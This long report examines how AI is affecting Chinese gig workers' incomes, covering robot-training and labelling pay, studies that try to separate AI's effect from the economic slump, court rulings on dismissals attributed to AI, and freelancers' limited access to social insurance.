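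Ginger River Review's *The People Teaching China's Robots to Work* gives the most exact account of the pay. It is a translation of an October 2026 article from Guyu Lab, a reporting platform under Tencent News. The writer took a casual job that involved wearing electrodes on the fingers and forearm and copying movements from videos. One day's work included squeezing a toothpaste tube 240 times and lifting a water bottle 1,200 times. A record counted if the writer repeated a movement for two minutes and the signal scored at least 90. The company paid 180 yuan for a quota of 155 records, or 1.16 yuan each, and offered 1.40 yuan per record for overtime. The supervisor demanded at least ten records every half-hour. At that pace, the quota takes seven and three-quarter hours and pays about 23 yuan an hour.

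Other rates are similar. The Standard reports that companies advertise about 20 yuan an hour or 200 a day for people to wear sensors while they fold clothes or tighten screws. A student named Sun earned 120 yuan for a day shift and 135 for a night shift, according to Hindustan Times' *China's new robot-training jobs pay up to $900 a month*, citing the South China Morning Post. Guo Hongjuan, a mother in Jiangsu province, makes around 4,000 yuan a month recording herself at home for about six hours a day. ProTV's *China recrutează „antrenori de roboți”* reports that people who film their own chores can earn 70 to 80 yuan ($10 to $12) a day.

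None of this work requires a qualification, but steering a robot with a headset and controllers takes more practice. Mint's *Workers in China are teaching robots everyday chores* relays Reuters' finding that beginners sometimes need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement and experienced trainers about 50. ProTV counted at least 30 sites at the end of 2025 and 70 more opened in 2026. But many workers quit within weeks. Liu Yun, 40, who took the work after losing a job in the car industry, said that washing dishes and wiping tables 200 times a day was already her limit.

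### AI video and one-person companies

Some people who lost work on film sets could in principle help make the AI dramas that replaced them. One maker of AI comic dramas in Wuhan grew from just over 20 creators to nearly 100 in a year, according to Xinhua's *Chinese youth embrace new careers as AI boom reshapes job market*. The company has also opened an online platform where students and stay-at-home parents turn scripts into videos. Its technical director says anyone can start after simple training, which is a reason to expect low pay. Caixin Global (2026) reported in June that Xia Xue, an early adopter of AI tools, lost a job because the employer had switched to AI-generated content and could now hire cheaper people.

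AI dramas may have created a good deal of work, though much of it probably earned nothing. About 390,000 AI dramas were released in the first eight months of 2026. If each took 15 to 50 person-days, the range for small teams, together they took 6 to 19 million person-days. The figure is probably near the bottom of that range, since one person can make a simple drama quickly. By comparison, micro-dramas provided about 25 million person-days of work in an average eight months of 2025, based on the Peking University estimate.

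The American company Mercor offers $40 to $50 an hour, roughly 270 to 340 yuan, to people who generate clips with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Applicants for the job, advertised as *Douyin or Jianying User (Video Annotation)*, need accounts on two Chinese apps. But Yang found that workers in China can't use American data-work platforms, so few of them are likely to earn that rate.

Other people use AI to start businesses on their own. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes an evening in Hangzhou where a programmer barely past 20 taught about ten others to build websites and apps with AI tools. They call themselves one-person companies. They have no employer, so their income depends on finding clients, and the article quotes a description of such people as able to "just barely make the rent". The Wire China reports that Yajun Zhang, whose consultancy runs on AI agents,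 started with much more experience, having worked for the World Economic Forum and the advisory firm Brunswick.

Officials encourage such businesses. Wuhan's technology district offers AI entrepreneurs office space and interest-free loans. China Daily (2025) wrote that the "one-person unicorn", a billion-dollar start-up with one worker, was coming closer. Such a company would be a very rare exception, so it can't be used to estimate what the people in the Hangzhou living room can expect to earn.

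### Can the new work replace lost income?

Per hour, some of the new work pays better than driving. The difficulty is getting enough of it.

| Work | Yuan per hour | What limits monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Basic labelling, one Xpert worker | About 80 | Only 10–15 hours of work a month |
| Expert tasks, if each takes three hours | 33–167 | Rejections and the supply of tasks |
| Robot data in a studio | About 23 | Fatigue |
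| Food delivery, 2025 average | 37.3 | The number of orders |
| Ride-hailing, Bao Zhang | About 13.6 after car costs | Already about 17 hours a day |

Robot data work at 180 yuan a day would bring in 4,680 yuan over 26 days, a large improvement for a film extra in Hengdian who gets one 90-yuan job every ten days. The daily rate is also slightly higher than what Deng, a laid-off accountant in Beijing, earned from deliveries. He wrote in his online diary that on a good day he could make 160 yuan from about 18 of them.

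Skilled freelancers have more income to replace. Shen Anyu, the narrator whose voice was cloned, earns roughly 15,000 yuan a month less than at his peak. To make that up from expert tasks at 300 yuan each, he would need to have 50 accepted by the platform every month. He could do them in 150 hours at three hours each, but one person is unlikely to get that many, and a narrator may not qualify for the better-paid tasks in law or medicine.

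The numbers of workers are harder to compare. The 95,000 annotators and Xpert's 50,000 experts add up to 145,000 people at most, and many of the experts have other jobs. Micro-dramas alone employed about 690,000 people in 2025. If a quarter of them lost most of their work in 2026, that would be more than 170,000 people. Most of the annotation jobs existed before live-action filming collapsed, so they can't count as replacements for the lost filming work. Robot-data workers would add to the number of people doing AI work, but there is no national count of them.

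Recruitment figures for salaried jobs show the same shift from one kind of work to another. In the first quarter of 2026, demand fell by 29% for editors and 21% for visual designers, while demand for people with AI skills rose by 73%, according to Zhaopin figures in Caixin Global. We can't tell whether the gain was larger than the loss without the number of vacancies behind each percentage.

### New job titles and certificates

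On 9 September 2026 the labour ministry and other departments recognised 11 new occupations and 23 specialties within existing ones. They include AI agent developers and robot technicians, but also incense makers and cut-flower processors, according to Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026). Recognition leads to a national standard for training and assessment, but it doesn't guarantee workers any orders or a rate of pay.

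The ministry expects each new AI occupation to create 300,000 to 500,000 jobs in its early stages. More than 20 of the occupations identified in the past five years involve AI, which implies at least 6 to 10 million jobs. AI trainer, a job that includes labelling data, is one of the oldest of these occupations and was recognised in 2020. Five years later, the annotation bases employed 95,000 people, well below the forecast range. The comparison isn't exact because some trainers work elsewhere, but it gives reason to doubt the forecast.

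State media and officials promote the work. *China Expands New Labor Brands Like AI Trainers to Boost Youth Employment* (Guo, 2025) reports that the ministry presented AI trainers as a "labour brand" for young people at a conference in November 2025. The Hangzhou government's July 2026 video *Inside China's newest career* presents national certification as a mark of the AI professional. In Shanghai, 16,300 people took AI-trainer assessments in 2025 and nearly 11,000 received certificates, according to Xinhua's *AI drives new career frontiers in China* (2026).

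*China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) reports that workers have complained on social media about low pay, repetitive tasks, few chances of promotion and certificates that employers don't value. These posts can't show how common such complaints are. Both accounts may be accurate, because the title "AI trainer" covers researchers who design data for companies as well as people who draw boxes around cars. A shortage of researchers does little to help workers whose certificates lead only to labelling jobs.

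### Who would pay for retraining?

People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has called for lifelong learning and emphasised retraining over protecting existing jobs. Many of the Chinese economists Farquharson surveys doubt that there is money for this, or that the new jobs will appear soon enough.

Many workers pay for their own training. Caixin Global (2026) reported in September that Liu Haolun, a 3D character artist, spent 20,000 yuan on a crash course and got a job as an AI trainer at a large internet company. Fang Ye, a recent graduate, stopped looking for work and paid 28,800 yuan for three months of training in AI film directing. A person collecting robot data at 180 yuan a day would need 160 days to earn that much. The course may be worth the fee, since short-drama companies are looking for people who can both direct and use AI. But some sellers have exploited workers' fear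 of AI, and the largest platforms have removed influencers who sold poor, overpriced courses.

The state already subsidises training for more than 30 million people through 2027, according to iChongqing, and the October 2026 guidelines call for a rapid expansion of AI courses. Even if every place went to a flexible worker, the training would reach at most about 15% of them. At the price Liu paid, 30 million places would cost 600 billion yuan, so most of the subsidised courses are presumably much shorter or simpler than his.

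Some of the money spent on training also does little to prepare people for different work. Sixth Tone reports that when orders run out at the inland labelling centres, managers send workers to official training sessions that are really basic labelling practice. Those who sign in get a subsidy of 50 yuan a day, which gives them some income and keeps them available until the next batch of orders.

One proposal is for "skills accounts" funded by the state, employers and workers. This would spread the cost for a salaried designer, but a freelancer with changing clients has no employer to pay a share, so a platform or the state would have to cover it, or the freelancer would have to pay more. The economist Cai Fang would combine lifelong training with broader income support and pensions that don't depend on contributions, according to Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption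 in China* (2026). That would also help people for whom retraining fails.

Retraining is a poor investment if AI soon takes over the new job too. All ten of Yang's interviewees said they were getting less work as AI advanced, and that the remaining tasks were harder and took longer. Some of the demand has moved from simple labelling to work that requires professional knowledge, which helps lawyers and engineers more than the mothers in the inland computer rooms. The Wuhan company's video platform already generates everything from the storyboard to the finished film, so a course in writing instructions for such tools could quickly become outdated.

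Robot training may last longer, because so few robots can yet do useful work. However, three staff members on a subsidised project told Reuters that the project had no clear route to profit, because costs were high and data sold cheaply, Mint reports. Careless recording could also keep the price low. The student sitting beside the Guyu Lab writer kept uploading records after a sensor had fallen off his finger, and the system still counted them. If local governments stop paying for such projects, the jobs could disappear well before robots learn to do the chores.

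## How much of the fall in income is due to AI?

No published study appears to have measured what share of Chinese gig workers' lost income is due to AI. The share must differ a lot between trades. AI was the main reason film crews lost work in 2026, but robotaxis make too few trips to explain the fall in most drivers' incomes. The share is harder to estimate for translators, illustrators and designers, because generative AI became available to their clients when many of those clients were already short of money.

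### What else has lowered pay

Chinese households are spending cautiously. Fortune (2026) reports that this is partly because people fear for their jobs, and that a long housing downturn has reduced their wealth. Freelancers soon lose income as couples look for cheaper wedding photographers and developers with unsold flats order fewer brochures. Gig workers also face more competition from the downturn, because many former builders now drive or deliver. In ride-hailing, the platforms' price war lowers fares whether or not a city has robotaxis.

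More people would be looking for gig work even without AI. About 12 million students graduate each year, and youth unemployment was 16.3% in April 2026, near its record, according to The Wire China. The newsletter *notes on AI, labor, and China* attributes the surplus of graduates to a government push for mass university enrolment that began in 1999. If new graduates take up gig work as often as the classes of 2020 and 2021 did, nearly two million of them will become gig workers each year, at least for a time. That is almost three times as many people as worked on micro-dramas in 2025.

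Several economists think AI has so far played only a small direct part in China's weak job market. Leah Fahy, senior China economist at the research firm Capital Economics, told The Wire China that she blames AI less than the economy's growing dependence on exports. Industry needs fewer workers than the rest of the economy, so employment grows slowly when factories do well and other sectors weaken. Capital Economics makes a similar argument about graduate hiring in other countries, where inexperienced people usually suffer first when firms slow recruitment. Ekkehard Ernst, the ILO's chief macroeconomist, also attributes youth unemployment mostly to the economic slowdown, according to Carol Yang's *AI ‘collusion’ forcing down wages a bigger threat than job-stealing robots*.

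Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group visited dozens of Chinese companies in 2025 and found that all of them were introducing AI, but she says the resulting job losses don't yet show in national statistics. Vincent Chan, a strategist at the advisory firm Aletheia Capital, says AI accounts for little of the recent weakness and expects the problem to get worse once AI has a larger effect.

All these economists are talking about employment in the whole country, so they could be right even if most translators have lost half their income. By some estimates, fewer than a quarter of China's 725 million workers have white-collar jobs. If a million freelancers with average earnings each lost half their income, the total earned by all workers would fall by only 0.07%.

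### When AI and the slump act together

A company with a smaller budget has more reason to try AI. Sangdan Baimu and Tang report that falling revenue and the slowdown remain the main pressures behind layoffs, and that AI lets struggling companies maintain output with fewer people. Suppose a shop would have kept its illustrator if either sales had held up or image generators didn't exist. Weak sales and AI are then each responsible for the whole loss of her income from the shop, so their shares add up to more than 100%.

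AI may also be one reason for the weak demand. If people put off buying a flat because they expect AI to take their job, some of the damage from the housing slump is an indirect effect of AI. Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Will AI job fears hurt China's housing market?* expect this kind of caution, but there isn't enough data to measure it.

Workers can lose income because of AI that doesn't do their job. A publicist at a music distributor relied on outsourced workers at streaming platforms to sort songs. The platforms dismissed these workers because managers believed AI could take over, then passed much of the work to their remaining full-time staff. Sangdan Baimu and Tang report that questions which once took five minutes to answer now take half a day. A study of what AI can do would not count the outsourced workers' lost income, because the managers overestimated AI.

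### Comparing exposed and unexposed trades

Economists usually separate the effect of AI from that of a slump by comparing workers whose tasks AI can do with similar workers whose tasks it can't. The slump should hurt both groups, so if illustrators, for example, lose more income over three years than wedding photographers, the extra loss may be due to AI.

| | Monthly income before (yuan) | Monthly income after (yuan) | Fall |
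|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators (exposed) | 10,000 | 6,000 | 40% |
| Wedding photographers (unexposed) | 8,000 | 6,000 | 25% |
| Illustrators, if they had done only as badly as the photographers | 10,000 | 7,500 | 25% |

The illustrators' incomes fell by 15 percentage points more than the photographers'. By this estimate, AI cost each illustrator 1,500 of the 4,000 yuan lost, or three-eighths. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts the change in one group from the change in another. It works only if both groups would have lost the same percentage of their income without AI. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without AI, but they can check whether the two groups' incomes changed by similar percentages before AI arrived.

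The estimate is too low if displaced workers move into the comparison trade. Suppose some illustrators start photographing weddings, which pushes down photographers' fees. Without these newcomers, photographers would have lost 20% of their income instead of 25%. Illustrators would also have lost 20% without AI and earned 8,000 yuan, so AI cost them 2,000 yuan, or half of the fall. The comparison also wrongly attributes the photographers' extra loss of 5 percentage points to the slump, when AI caused it.

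Something similar happens when a laid-off office worker starts driving for a ride-hailing app, but how much this distorts comparisons in China is uncertain. Tang's figures for 2025 show more crowding in online work than in driving and delivery.

The estimate can also be too high. Companies often cut advertising early in a slump, which hurts illustrators more than wedding photographers. If illustrators would have lost 32% without AI, then AI accounts for only 8 points, or a fifth of the fall. A badly chosen comparison group can produce an absurd answer. Delivery riders' pay rose by about 10% in 2025 because customers ordered more meals, so comparing illustrators with riders could suggest that AI caused more than the whole of the illustrators' loss.

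Researchers in the US have also had to separate AI's effects from other causes. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a 2026 study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that job adverts fell more in occupations exposed to AI. But that trend began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so something else must have started it. A Danish comparison cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) found that companies' adoption of AI was not the main reason fewer people at the start of their careers had jobs.

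### What Chinese job adverts show

The most quoted Chinese figures are Zhaopin's for the first quarter of 2026. They show demand falling by 29% for editors, 23% for customer service staff and 21% for visual designers, and rising by 73% for language-model skills. Sangdan Baimu and Tang report these changes without a figure for all jobs on the site. Global Neighbours' *How AI is mining worker data to reshape the labor market* reports that overall hiring in 2026 has been weaker than in the previous two years, so the falls may partly reflect a general decline. If adverts for all jobs had fallen by 15%, that decline could account for about half of the drop for editors, but if they had fallen by 5%, most of the drop would need another explanation.

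Zhaopin's numbers are also for salaried jobs, and it isn't clear how a fall in those affects freelancers. Companies that stop hiring editors may give the work to AI or to freelancers. Li Qiang, a vice-president of Zhaopin, predicts that companies may eventually keep only 40% of their core staff as full-time employees and rely more on flexible labour. Freelancers could then get more orders but also face more competition from former employees.

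The economist Dandan Zhang and her colleagues at Peking University and Zhaopin have measured which Chinese occupations AI could affect. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) describe the method in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a review of research on AI and inequality. Zhang's team took about 1.25 million Zhaopin job adverts from January 2018 to May 2024 and matched the duties in them to 2,087 work activities in an American occupational database. They used an AI tool to score how likely a language model was to replace each activity, then weighted the scores by how important each activity was to the job.

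*Large language models affecting jobs* (Li, 2025) puts the exposure index for editing and translation at 0.89 in 2024, up 0.09 from 2022. For human resources, administration, finance and law it was 0.68. Peking University's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?* (Zhang, 2025) lists cleaners, porters, cooks and dishwashers among the least exposed. The index measures what a model could do, and some clients still want a person, so a score of 0.89 doesn't mean that translators have lost 89% of their work or pay.

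Recruitment in the most affected occupations shrank between 2022 and 2024. In Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026), Zhang attributes this to companies preferring to stop recruiting beginners and keep the staff they have. But a client who freezes spending on a freelancer has in effect dismissed her.

In its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), the consultancy PwC divided occupations in mainland China into four groups by their exposure to AI. Between 2018 and 2025, job adverts fell by 47% in the most exposed group and grew by 16% in the least exposed.

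But the comparison starts more than four years before ChatGPT, so other changes in those years could have contributed to the gap. PwC also found that adverts asking for AI skills fell sharply in 2023, which it says was mainly because companies that had been expanding started cutting costs. The same cutbacks probably reduced hiring for other exposed office jobs. Between 2024 and 2025, when AI tools were improving quickly, adverts for the most exposed group rose from 4.4 million to 4.6 million, while those for less exposed groups declined. PwC warns that its data cover China's large informal labour market poorly, which includes many gig workers.

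A much larger set of job adverts gives a similar result, but the cause is just as uncertain. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, collected 752.6 million adverts from five Chinese recruitment sites between January 2022 and June 2026. They identified 44,479 tasks in the text and scored each from 0 to 1 for how much of it a language model could do. Delivery riders' tasks averaged about 0.15, accountants' 0.49 and Java programmers' 0.64.

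On the two largest sites, an occupation that scored 0.1 higher than another on AI exposure lost, on average, about 12% more of its share of adverts between the end of 2023 and early 2026. That is a steep decline, but exposure accounts for only about 6% of the variation between occupations. Some highly exposed occupations grew, and some with little exposure shrank.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether slumps in particular industries could explain the shift away from exposed work. The shift remained when they left out property, construction, and information and software, so the property crash is not the whole explanation. However, they say that a general fall in demand and AI fit the pattern equally well. Sales jobs were among those that shrank most, and a general slump would reduce those too.

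None of these four sources measures what anyone earned. *AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) does, using individual wages from a national household survey. It found that wages were 0.2–0.3% higher for every 1,000 additional AI-related job adverts in a city, with the gains going to women. But the wage data end in 2022, before generative AI could have had much effect. The adverts also measure companies' hiring of AI specialists, rather than clients' use of AI to avoid hiring a freelancer.

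### A leaked image generator and a Chinese art platform

The most direct Chinese evidence on freelance orders comes from the period around 6 October 2022, when hackers leaked the software of NovelAI, an American image generator trained on anime pictures. People in China had little access to such tools before the leak, which let anyone with a suitable computer make anime characters at almost no cost.

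Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used the leak to study Mihuashi, a Chinese site where clients commission artists. Their data cover 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023. They compared full-length drawings of anime characters, which the leaked model could produce, with wallpapers, which it was unlikely to draw well. Prices and orders in the two categories had moved in parallel before the leak.

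Compared with wallpapers, the average price of a character drawing fell by about 47%, the number of orders more than tripled, and the total value of orders rose by about 76%. The paper gives these changes as −64%, +121% and +56% because the researchers read logarithmic coefficients as percentages. A coefficient of −0.643 means that the price was multiplied by e^−0.643, or 0.53, a fall of 47%. The published percentages are also inconsistent with each other, because 121% more orders at a price 64% lower would reduce the total value by about 20%, not raise it by 56%.

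Most of the growth came from people ordering pictures for personal use, while prices for commercial work fell by only about 9%. So when AI made pictures cheaper, many people ordered one for the first time. In this favourable case, lower prices brought enough extra orders to raise total spending.

Artists may not have been better off, because Zhang and colleagues measured the value of all orders in a category, and each artist's income depends on how many artists shared them. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of completed orders afterwards, so few went to newcomers to the site. But some of those artists may have been inactive before or switched from other kinds of drawing. An artist also had to finish a picture in about half the time to earn the same per hour.

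There are other reasons for caution. The prices are the lowest amounts in the budget ranges that clients posted, which may differ from what they paid. The paper's reported statistical certainty is very high, but this means little because it compares only two categories. The data stop less than five months after the leak, when clients still needed an artist to correct details that the software got wrong. The illustrators who described falling incomes in 2026 were competing with much better tools.

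### Freelance platforms abroad

Studies of global freelance platforms cover more trades and longer periods. In *Is generative AI a job killer?*, published by Brookings, Hui and Reshef compared freelancers in occupations more and less exposed to AI after new tools came out in 2022, and found larger losses among experienced freelancers. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2026), the journal version of an earlier study, found that translators lost income while web developers gained. Knowledge at Wharton describes research on 312,143 freelancers and the jobs they applied for before and after ChatGPT's release.

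*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compares the number of posts from clients for work that is easy to automate, such as writing and coding, with the number for work that depends more on manual effort. It uses 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) instead follows 49,610 freelancers on Upwork and the 2.26 million contracts they won between January 2021 and March 2026.

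| Study | What it measures | Result after AI tools arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Income and contracts | Exposed freelancers: earnings down 5%, contracts down 2% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Income and jobs taken | Translators' earnings down 29.7%; web developers' earnings up |
| Knowledge at Wharton | Income and contracts, whole platform | Totals steady, with many new freelancers |
| Zhang and colleagues (China) | Order prices and total value | Prices down about 47%, total value up about 76% |
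| Siddiq and Zhang | Contracts won | Clients give less weight to skill and more to price |
| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts | Posts for easily automated writing and coding down 21% |

Hui and Reshef's 5% loss is compatible with the 29.7% loss in translation because it is an average over many exposed occupations, including some in which AI may have helped people work faster, while translation is among the most exposed. Hasan, citing Demirci and colleagues, notes that job posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Illustrators' incomes didn't necessarily fall by the same amount, because a post can be worth ten dollars or ten thousand.

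Freelancers' average income can also fall while their total income stays the same. If 20% more freelancers share the same amount of money, the average freelancer earns 17% less. Part of that loss could be due to AI if AI allowed the newcomers to do the work, though some may have come for other reasons.

Most of these studies end in 2023, and the losses may have grown since. Siddiq and Zhang found that in the most exposed categories, a freelancer's skills, credentials and reputation became 7.8% less important in predicting who won contracts, while price became 1.1% more important. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers. These changes grew over time and were largest in early 2026, when the data end. Their sample leaves out everyone who had closed their account by March 2026, so it probably misses some of the people who lost most.

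Qiao and colleagues' result allows a rough calculation for Chinese translators. Du Qinchun, a translator in Chengdu, says that pay in the industry has more than halved. If a translator's income has dropped from 100 to 50, and AI made it 29.7% lower than it would otherwise have been, the income without AI would be about 71 (50 divided by 0.703). AI would then account for 21 of the 50 points lost, or roughly two fifths of the fall, and other causes for the remaining 29.

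This calculation only illustrates how the evidence could fit together. The 29.7% comes from a global platform's data, which end in October 2023, and machine translation has improved since. If AI now lowers translators' incomes by 40%, the same calculation attributes two thirds of the fall to AI. Du was also describing pay in general, which may have fallen by more or less than people's incomes.

### Who holds the missing data?

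Freelance and ride-hailing platforms have most of the data researchers would need to estimate AI's effect on incomes. Sites such as ZBJ and Mihuashi have records of what each freelancer earned from each order, going back to before 2022. Researchers could use these records to follow the same illustrators and photographers for years, including those who stopped getting work, and to see whether people who lost orders in a trade exposed to AI moved into another trade on the same site.

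Zhaopin could publish the change for all jobs, and the National Bureau of Statistics could release the pay data from its labour force survey. The household survey that Fang and colleagues used would also help if researchers could compare its 2022 wages with those from a later round. Officials now plan to monitor AI's effect on jobs, and this monitoring might make some of these figures public.

Data on how much clients use AI are just as scarce. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi call for better measures of this, and for research on how AI affects people in flexible employment. Exposure scores treat all translators' clients alike, although a drug company may still insist on a human translator while a small online shop uses a chatbot for everything. In the United States, Stevens could see companies spend less on freelancers and more on AI because both payments appeared in the same expense records. Chinese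 payment and accounting companies presumably have similar records, but no comparable Chinese study seems to exist.

Even complete platform records would miss people like Xia Tian, who finds translation clients through his own social media account, so only a survey can reach them. In a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, about 12% of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers said generative AI had reduced their income over the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Of all respondents, 9.3% had lost between 10% and 50% of their income, and 2.7% had lost more than half.

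The Japanese respondents judged for themselves whether AI had reduced their income, and they may have been wrong. But the survey does give the share of people in a group of trades who say they lost income to AI, and how much they say they lost. No published survey seems to do this for China. A Chinese version could ask about rates, orders, hours and costs in 2021 and now, instead of relying on people's own explanations. It would need to include trades that AI can't easily do, and people who have left translation or illustration for other work.

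## What protection does a gig worker have when AI takes the work?

Even a freelancer who could prove that she lost orders to AI could claim almost nothing. Chinese courts have ruled that a company can't dismiss an employee simply because AI now does the job, but those rulings depend on a labour contract. People without one can join parts of the social insurance system at their own expense, but none of these replaces income from lost orders. The rules for platform workers that the government proposed in October 2026 don't cover freelancers.

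### What employees have won in court

China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract if "objective circumstances" have changed so much that it can't be carried out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. L&E Global's *Replacing Employees with AI is an Operational Decision, not Force Majeure* (2026), from an alliance of employment law firms, describes a Beijing case in which an employer used this rule to defend a dismissal and lost. The worker, Liu, had collected map data by hand since 2009. In early 2024 his company switched to automated collection with AI and closed his department, and that December it dismissed him. An arbitration panel held that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, so it couldn't pass the ordinary risk of new technology on to Liu, and two courts agreed.

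In Hangzhou, a 35-year-old named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the answers of AI models until the models took over the checking. His company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. According to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the city's intermediate court ruled that a "major change" means something like a merger or a relocation, and that a job with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. Zhou learned that AI was the reason only when he went to arbitration. The company had first blamed the economy and never produced documents showing how AI had replaced him, as 世界新聞網's *「負責AI的主管被AI幹掉了」 杭州公司裁員 法院這樣判* reports.

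Severance in China is normally one month's pay for each year of service, a sum lawyers call N. An employer owes N plus a month's pay in place of notice for a dismissal because of changed circumstances, and 2N for an unlawful one. Zhou's company offered him 311,695 yuan, and the court awarded him 261,695 yuan, almost certainly on top of that offer. The figures fit if N was 286,695 yuan, since adding a month's salary of 25,000 yuan gives the offer, and doubling N gives 573,390 yuan, the offer and the award combined. That total is about 23 months' pay.

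The Guangzhou case is closest to freelance work because it concerns a graphic designer, Wei. His company abolished his post after three years, arguing that AI could do the work, and paid him about 41,000 yuan. The courts ordered it to pay about 35,000 more. The company said it had offered him a broader design job but couldn't prove it. The court took the claimed offer as a sign that the company still needed designers.

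But the Guangzhou judge did not rule out all such dismissals. In *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌*, a Southern Metropolis Daily report, 赵 (2026) quotes her explanation that courts must ask whether AI's replacement of a particular job was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control. An employer might pass that test if it no longer needed any designers and had tried to retrain or reassign the one it had. According to 世界新聞網's *杭男因「AI替崗」被炒 法院認定公司違規須賠26萬元*, the Hangzhou court also thought that AI had not yet advanced far enough to replace workers' jobs in substance. Courts may find it harder to reach that conclusion as AI models improve.

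In The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), Zhou's lawyer says people are far more willing to sue now that the Hangzhou court has presented Zhou's case as one that others can follow. Labour disputes in the city had already risen by 62% in 2025, to 12,359, for many reasons. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, doubts that the state has the capacity or interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. In Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, an NPR story, he also says that losing a job at 35 could feel like an existential crisis because many tech companies consider that too old.

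### Why the rulings don't reach freelancers

Suppose a freelance designer had drawn for Wei's company for the same three years and earned the same money. The company then switches to an image generator and stops sending her orders. It hasn't ended a labour contract, so no court will ask whether its reason was lawful. She is owed neither ordinary nor doubled severance, because she has no years of service as an employee.

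In 2021, Chongqing's human resources bureau issued guidance, in line with national policy, that puts workers like her under civil law. She can sue a client who doesn't pay for a finished drawing, but not over a drawing the client never ordered, unless the contract promised her a minimum amount of work. Film crews are in a similar position when a company cancels a shoot before hiring them.

Some people who are called freelancers are employees in practice. The law professor Shen Jianfeng explains in China Youth Daily's *新就业形态劳动者权益保障迎新规* (2026) that courts look at how someone works as well as what the contract says, and that the October draft does the same. An illustrator who keeps fixed hours under one company's supervision may be able to claim employee status, but one who works from home for six clients, the kind most people would call a freelancer, almost certainly can't.

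### What social insurance would pay

| Insurance | Can a freelancer join? | Who pays? | What she gets if orders stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Generally only as someone's employee | Employer and employee | Normally nothing |
| Employee pension | Yes, voluntarily | The freelancer | Nothing until retirement |
| Health | Yes, voluntarily | The freelancer, with a state subsidy in the basic scheme | Help with medical bills |
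| Injury cover for platform work | Only if she drives, delivers or carries freight through an app | The platform | Nothing unless she is hurt on a job |

Unemployment insurance is the natural protection against lost orders, but China designed it for employees. Under the national Social Insurance Law, employer and employee both contribute, and a person who loses a job involuntarily can claim after at least a year of contributions. A freelancer has no employer to pay half the contributions or to dismiss her. Someone who has just left a salaried job may have a claim based on that job, but it won't increase if freelance orders stop.

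Even among the officially unemployed, few receive unemployment benefits. IANS, citing the website Maldives Insight, reported 5.57 million recipients at the end of 2025, more than double the number four years earlier. An urban unemployment rate of 5.2% implies that roughly 25 million people were out of work, so about one in five was receiving benefits. Xinhua reported in May 2026 that Wang Xiaoping, the minister of human resources and social security, had promised to extend unemployment and injury insurance to more people during the current five-year plan. The minister did not specify a benefit level for freelancers.

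The pension system is more open to gig workers. Voluntary membership typically works as it does in a draft from Guangdong province, which lets sole traders without staff, uninsured part-timers and platform workers without a labour relationship apply to join the employee scheme. Applicants from other provinces need proof that they have registered their employment locally, which a freelancer with no fixed client may find awkward to get.

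By the end of 2024, 70.6 million flexible workers belonged to the employee pension scheme, according to *China's booming gig economy masks job market pain, strains welfare system* (2026), AsiaOne's fuller version of the Reuters story. That is about 35% of flexible workers if there are 200 million, and less if the higher estimates are right. Most migrant workers pay only into the basic scheme, whose pension can be as low as 163 yuan a month. A translator who stops contributing when she loses work will also have a smaller pension later.

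Injury cover has grown faster than any other part of the system. Ordinary work-injury insurance requires monthly contributions from an employer, which doesn't suit a rider who works through three apps in a week. In July 2022 the government began a trial in which platforms pay a small fee for each order and workers pay nothing. By the end of June 2026 the trial had enrolled more than 29.9 million people in 17 provinces, and the government planned to extend it to the whole country from July, according to Global Times' *China seeks public comment for labor protection rules covering flexible workers* (2026).

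Platforms pay very small fees under the trial. Chongqing's 2025 notice sets them at 0.01 yuan for a ride-hailing trip, 0.07 or 0.25 yuan for a delivery and 0.18 yuan for a local freight order. For the hypothetical driver described earlier, who makes 338 trips a month, the platform would pay 3.38 yuan a month. Shanghai's rules apply only to rides, deliveries and local freight, though officials may add other risky kinds of platform work in 2027. The scheme doesn't cover a cameraman who hurts his back on a film set, or compensate a driver whose passengers switch to robotaxis.

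### Why so few pay in voluntarily

Only two of the 12 flexible workers Reuters interviewed were voluntarily contributing to social insurance. Two others were covered through formal part-time jobs, and the rest preferred to save on their own. Angel An, a 24-year-old who finds tourists to drive around Shanghai through social media, would rather control her own money than wait decades for others to pay her. Bao Zhang has recurring pain in his ankles and knees from long hours in traffic but has not bought medical insurance. A pension feels too far away to him, and he expects it to be small.

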